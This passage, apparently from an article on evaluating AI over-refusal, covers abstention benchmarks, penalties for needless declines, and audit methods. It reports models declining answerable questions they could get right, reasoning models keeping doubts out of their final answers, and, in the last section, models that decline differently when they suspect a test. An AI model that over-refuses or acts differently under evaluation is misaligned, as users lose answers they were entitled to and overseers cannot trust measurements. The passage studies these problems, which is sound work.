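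Correcting Llama's stated confidence with a separate set of questions raised its score to 0.02, where declining everything scores 0. The correction removed the harm but left almost no benefit, because Llama got only 19% of the questions right. A score near zero can therefore come from a model that gets few questions right or from one that declines questions it would get right. The auditor still has to make the model guess to tell these cases apart.

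### The price of a needless decline

The Behavioral Alignment Score sets C at zero, while UtilityBench applies a penalty of 2 when a model declines an answerable question. Lei and colleagues explain the penalty by noting that a user who gets no answer may turn to customer support, which can handle only so many people. They showed that capping the number of needless declines leads to the same best policy as applying a fixed penalty to each one. That penalty equals the benefit of allowing one more needless decline, and it falls to zero if the support staff have time to spare.

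They then kept the 20 models' replies fixed and recalculated the ranking for penalties from 0 to 64. Between 0.5 and 4, only a few neighbouring models changed places. Larger changes began at 8 and became substantial from 16. As the penalty rose, Gemini 3.5 Flash fell and GPT-5.6 Sol climbed. Judging by the published rates, Gemini 3.5 Flash declined about 27% of the answerable questions and Sol about 3%.

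A developer who thinks C is between 0.5 and 4 can therefore use the ranking without knowing the exact value. The ranking's stability doesn't show that 2 is the right value, though. Half of the benchmark's questions have no answer, and C has no effect on those, so a smaller change in C might alter the ranking for an assistant whose users mostly ask answerable questions.

### Tests made of unanswerable questions

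*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of whether models decline unanswerable questions. It contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The questions fall into six groups: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer may have changed since training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the background lacks a necessary detail, or the user's meaning is unclear. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting the background from answerable ones, and they kept the originals for comparison.

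The models, from 2024 and early 2025, declined nearly every question in one set of known unknowns and almost none in a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better. Llama 3.1 declined about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues' main result is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. Recall alone rewards over-refusal, because a model that replies "I don't know" to everything scores 100%. They therefore also measured precision, the share of declines that were correct, but concentrated on recall because precision was generally high.

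A model that declines with high precision on a test can still decline many questions needlessly in use. Suppose a model declines 90% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. On a test with 500 of each, 90% of its declines are correct. If only 20 of 1,000 real questions are unanswerable, it declines 18 of those and 98 others, so only about 16% of its declines are correct.

Some evaluations leave out answerable questions. The SelfAware dataset has 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones chosen to resemble them. The answerable questions are therefore well suited to catching a model that declines whatever looks difficult. But *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains models to decline, reports only the refusal rate on the unanswerable questions. A rise in that rate could mean better judgement or just a greater tendency to decline any question.

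### What reasoning does to declining

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions were more accurate but declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science. They often filled in details missing from the question themselves. Allowing more reasoning raised accuracy further but did not make models better at declining, and on some questions made them worse, although results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

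The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to decline it.

In UtilityBench, reasoning also led newer models to answer more of the unanswerable questions, but it usually reduced needless declines. The third column in this table is calculated from the published rates. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it (at the highest setting for GPT-5.6 Luna).

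| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61% → 77% | 12% → 4% | 79% → 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58% → 76% | 16% → 4% | 86% → 68% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 68% → 75% | 8% → 8% | 85% → 76% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60% → 74% | 18% → 5% | 82% → 58% |

For three of the four models, reasoning removed most of the declines on answerable questions. A test with only unanswerable questions would produce only the last column, and reasoning would look purely harmful.

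Which effect matters more depends on what users ask. With a penalty of 2 for every error and every needless decline, reasoning would make MiMo V2.5 more useful as long as fewer than about 35% of questions were unanswerable, compared with half in UtilityBench.

### When the right option is missing

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) made two versions of each of 194 questions from research on the Arctic. Both versions offered four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". One version included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a fourth wrong answer. Eight recent models answered both versions three times at high reasoning effort.

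The table shows five of the models. The last column follows approximately from the published results.

| Model | Declined with the right option present | Declined with it removed | Right among answers given, right option present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
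| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |

On average, models declined only five percentage points more often when the right answer was removed, and only the increases for Astra and Fable 5.1 were clearly larger than chance. Part of the reason is that a model that doesn't know the answer can't notice that it is missing. That doesn't explain Astra's result. Astra picked the right option in about 34% of cases when it was available, but declined only 11 points more often when it was removed, so it seems to have chosen a wrong answer in most of the cases it would otherwise have got right.

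Astra had the highest decline rate, but when the right option was present, so few of its answers were wrong that it would be a better choice than Sol for any user whose error cost is above about 0.6. Claude Sonnet 5's caution is harder to defend, because it declined nearly half the questions, yet its answers were right no more often than those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which declined 6%.

Wilcox and colleagues also combined the results from both versions into one accuracy figure, which counts right answers and correct declines. Astra scored 54%, and the other seven models scored between 27% and 46%. A model that declined everything would have scored 50%. The test is small. No Arctic specialist reviewed its machine-written questions, so some of the answers it counts as right may be wrong.

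### A check for each policy

With a fixed tolerance for error, an auditor can test whether the model still answers questions it knows when it is allowed to decline. She asks each question ten times without letting the model decline, and keeps the questions it gets right every time. She then asks those again with declining allowed. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the model should still answer nearly all of them. Suppose a new version declines 60 of 600 such questions but also withholds 100 wrong answers on other questions. If declining itself does no harm, the change helps users whose L, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one, is above 0.6, and hurts those whose L is below it.

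When the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer, the auditor can set it to zero. Guessing then carries no risk, so every decline on an answerable question is a mistake, and she doesn't need to know the model's confidence. Wu, Tam and colleagues found that models still declined some questions when wrong answers carried no penalty. A model that never declines would pass this check, so she also has to raise the penalty and check that the model declines when it should.

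To check inference, she can use the earlier matched test, which puts the same question in a low-stakes and a high-stakes setting. The low-stakes version matters most for over-refusal. Suppose she takes 200 drug questions and 200 film questions that the model answers with the same measured confidence, and adds to each that the user is revising for a quiz. If the model declines 30% of the drug questions and 5% of the film questions, the subject alone is probably making it decline.

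As a control for that test, she also needs to change the wording in a way that doesn't affect the stakes. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of advice on whether patients need care, found that even strong models changed their recommendations after medically irrelevant changes to a patient's text.

An assistant that asks about the stakes can over-refuse by delaying an answer it could have given at once. To check for this, the auditor can copy the conversation at each point where the assistant asks and continue it with every likely reply. If the assistant does the same thing whether the user is studying or about to give the medicine, the question was useless. The auditor can then use the assistant's confidence to tell whether the mistake was asking the question or ignoring the reply. In the painkiller example, the assistant had no reason to ask at a confidence of 0.4 or 0.99, but at 0.8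 it was right to ask and failed to use the reply.

To check for needless hedging, an evaluator can count how often the assistant expresses doubt about answers that are reliably right. How reliable an answer must be before doubt is needless depends on how much harm an error would do. The evaluator should also count how often the assistant expresses doubt about wrong answers, and compare the two rates.

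### How HealthBench grades doubt

HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, applies some of these checks to 5,000 realistic conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and a reply's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar et al., 2025) describes two of the test's seven themes as hedging and seeking context.

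*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians also sorted some of the prompts into three groups by type of uncertainty. In the first, more information could reduce the uncertainty, because the user left out a detail or phrased the question unclearly. In the second, the uncertainty comes only from the limits of medical knowledge. The third involves no uncertainty. Asking the user for more information is useful only in the first group, hedging suits the second, and expressing doubt is unnecessary in the third.

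In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to give more details. The assistant can't reduce its uncertainty by asking, so the criteria reward a reply that addresses the question, hedges suitably and recommends professional advice. In another example, a doctor has a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis whose oxygen levels are falling. The criteria reward the assistant for telling the doctor early to get emergency help and for not asking for unnecessary context.

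Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion in 22.5% of cases overall, in 19% of those about hedging and in 30% of those about seeking context. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high for prompts with uncertainty that more information could reduce as for prompts with no uncertainty. Uncertainty from the limits of medicine made no difference. Physicians therefore agree less about whether an assistant should have asked a question than about whether it should have hedged, so small differences between models on seeking context mean little.

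OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical tasks, along with a version of its chatbot for medical staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access. This comparison measures overall performance, so a model could score well and still hedge needlessly. *IatroBench* (2026) addresses over-refusal more directly because it tests what models leave out of clinical answers. An assistant can give a reply that looks complete but withholds the one figure a carer needs.

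### Graders that misread hedges

Most large tests use a language model to decide whether a reply is an answer or a decline, and their grading instructions conflict on hedged replies. AbstentionBench counts a reply that expresses uncertainty or caveats as declining. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also counts "I am not sure" as declining. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a test of questions about a robot's surroundings, counts "Most likely red" as an answer. If a model hedges on 300 of 1,000 answerable questions and gives no answer to 50 others, its decline rate could be 35% under one set of instructions and 5% under another. A report on over-refusal should count hedges and non-answers separately.

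*DeclineCraft* (2026) also separates out replies that claim something doesn't exist, which a model may give when asked about something introduced after its training. Such a reply can look like a decline, but it is an unsupported claim, and *DeclineCraft* marks it as a wrong answer on answerable questions.

Even a grader with clear instructions makes mistakes. AbstentionBench's grader agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of replies. Suppose it mislabeled 12% of declines and 12% of answers, and a model declined 20 of 1,000 answerable questions. The grader would report about 135 declines, of which only about 18 would be real. When needless declines are rare, people need to read the replies that the grader flags.

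### Confidence that nobody can observe

Whether a decline is an over-refusal depends on how likely the model's answer was to be right. An auditor can't observe that probability, only whether a given answer is right. She therefore has to judge declines in groups, by making the model guess and checking how often guesses with similar confidence are right. A forced guess may differ from the answer the model would have given freely.

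The higher the threshold, the more guesses she needs. With 1,000 guesses that are right 98% of the time on average, chance alone can move the observed accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points either way, so she would have trouble telling whether the true accuracy is just above or just below the carer's threshold. For the student, whose threshold is 0.5, a few dozen guesses are enough to show that the assistant was wrong to decline when it was 90% confident in its answers.

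### Models that suspect a test

A model may also decline more or less often when a prompt looks like a test than when it replies to a user. An option labelled "I abstain" makes a test's purpose obvious, and a line with those words made Moon's small models decline far more often. The line also changed the instructions, so the models may not have been responding to signs of a test. Either way, the result doesn't carry over to ordinary chat.

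The auditor can put the same questions into ordinary messages, with no scoring rule or list of options, and compare the decline rates. If a model declines 20% of them in the test format and 8% in the messages, 8% is the better estimate of how often it would decline them for users. To learn whether the gap came from the format or from the model suspecting a test, she can vary the format while leaving the signs of a test in place. She should also check a sample of real conversations, with the users' permission, because a model may recognise even a carefully disguised test.
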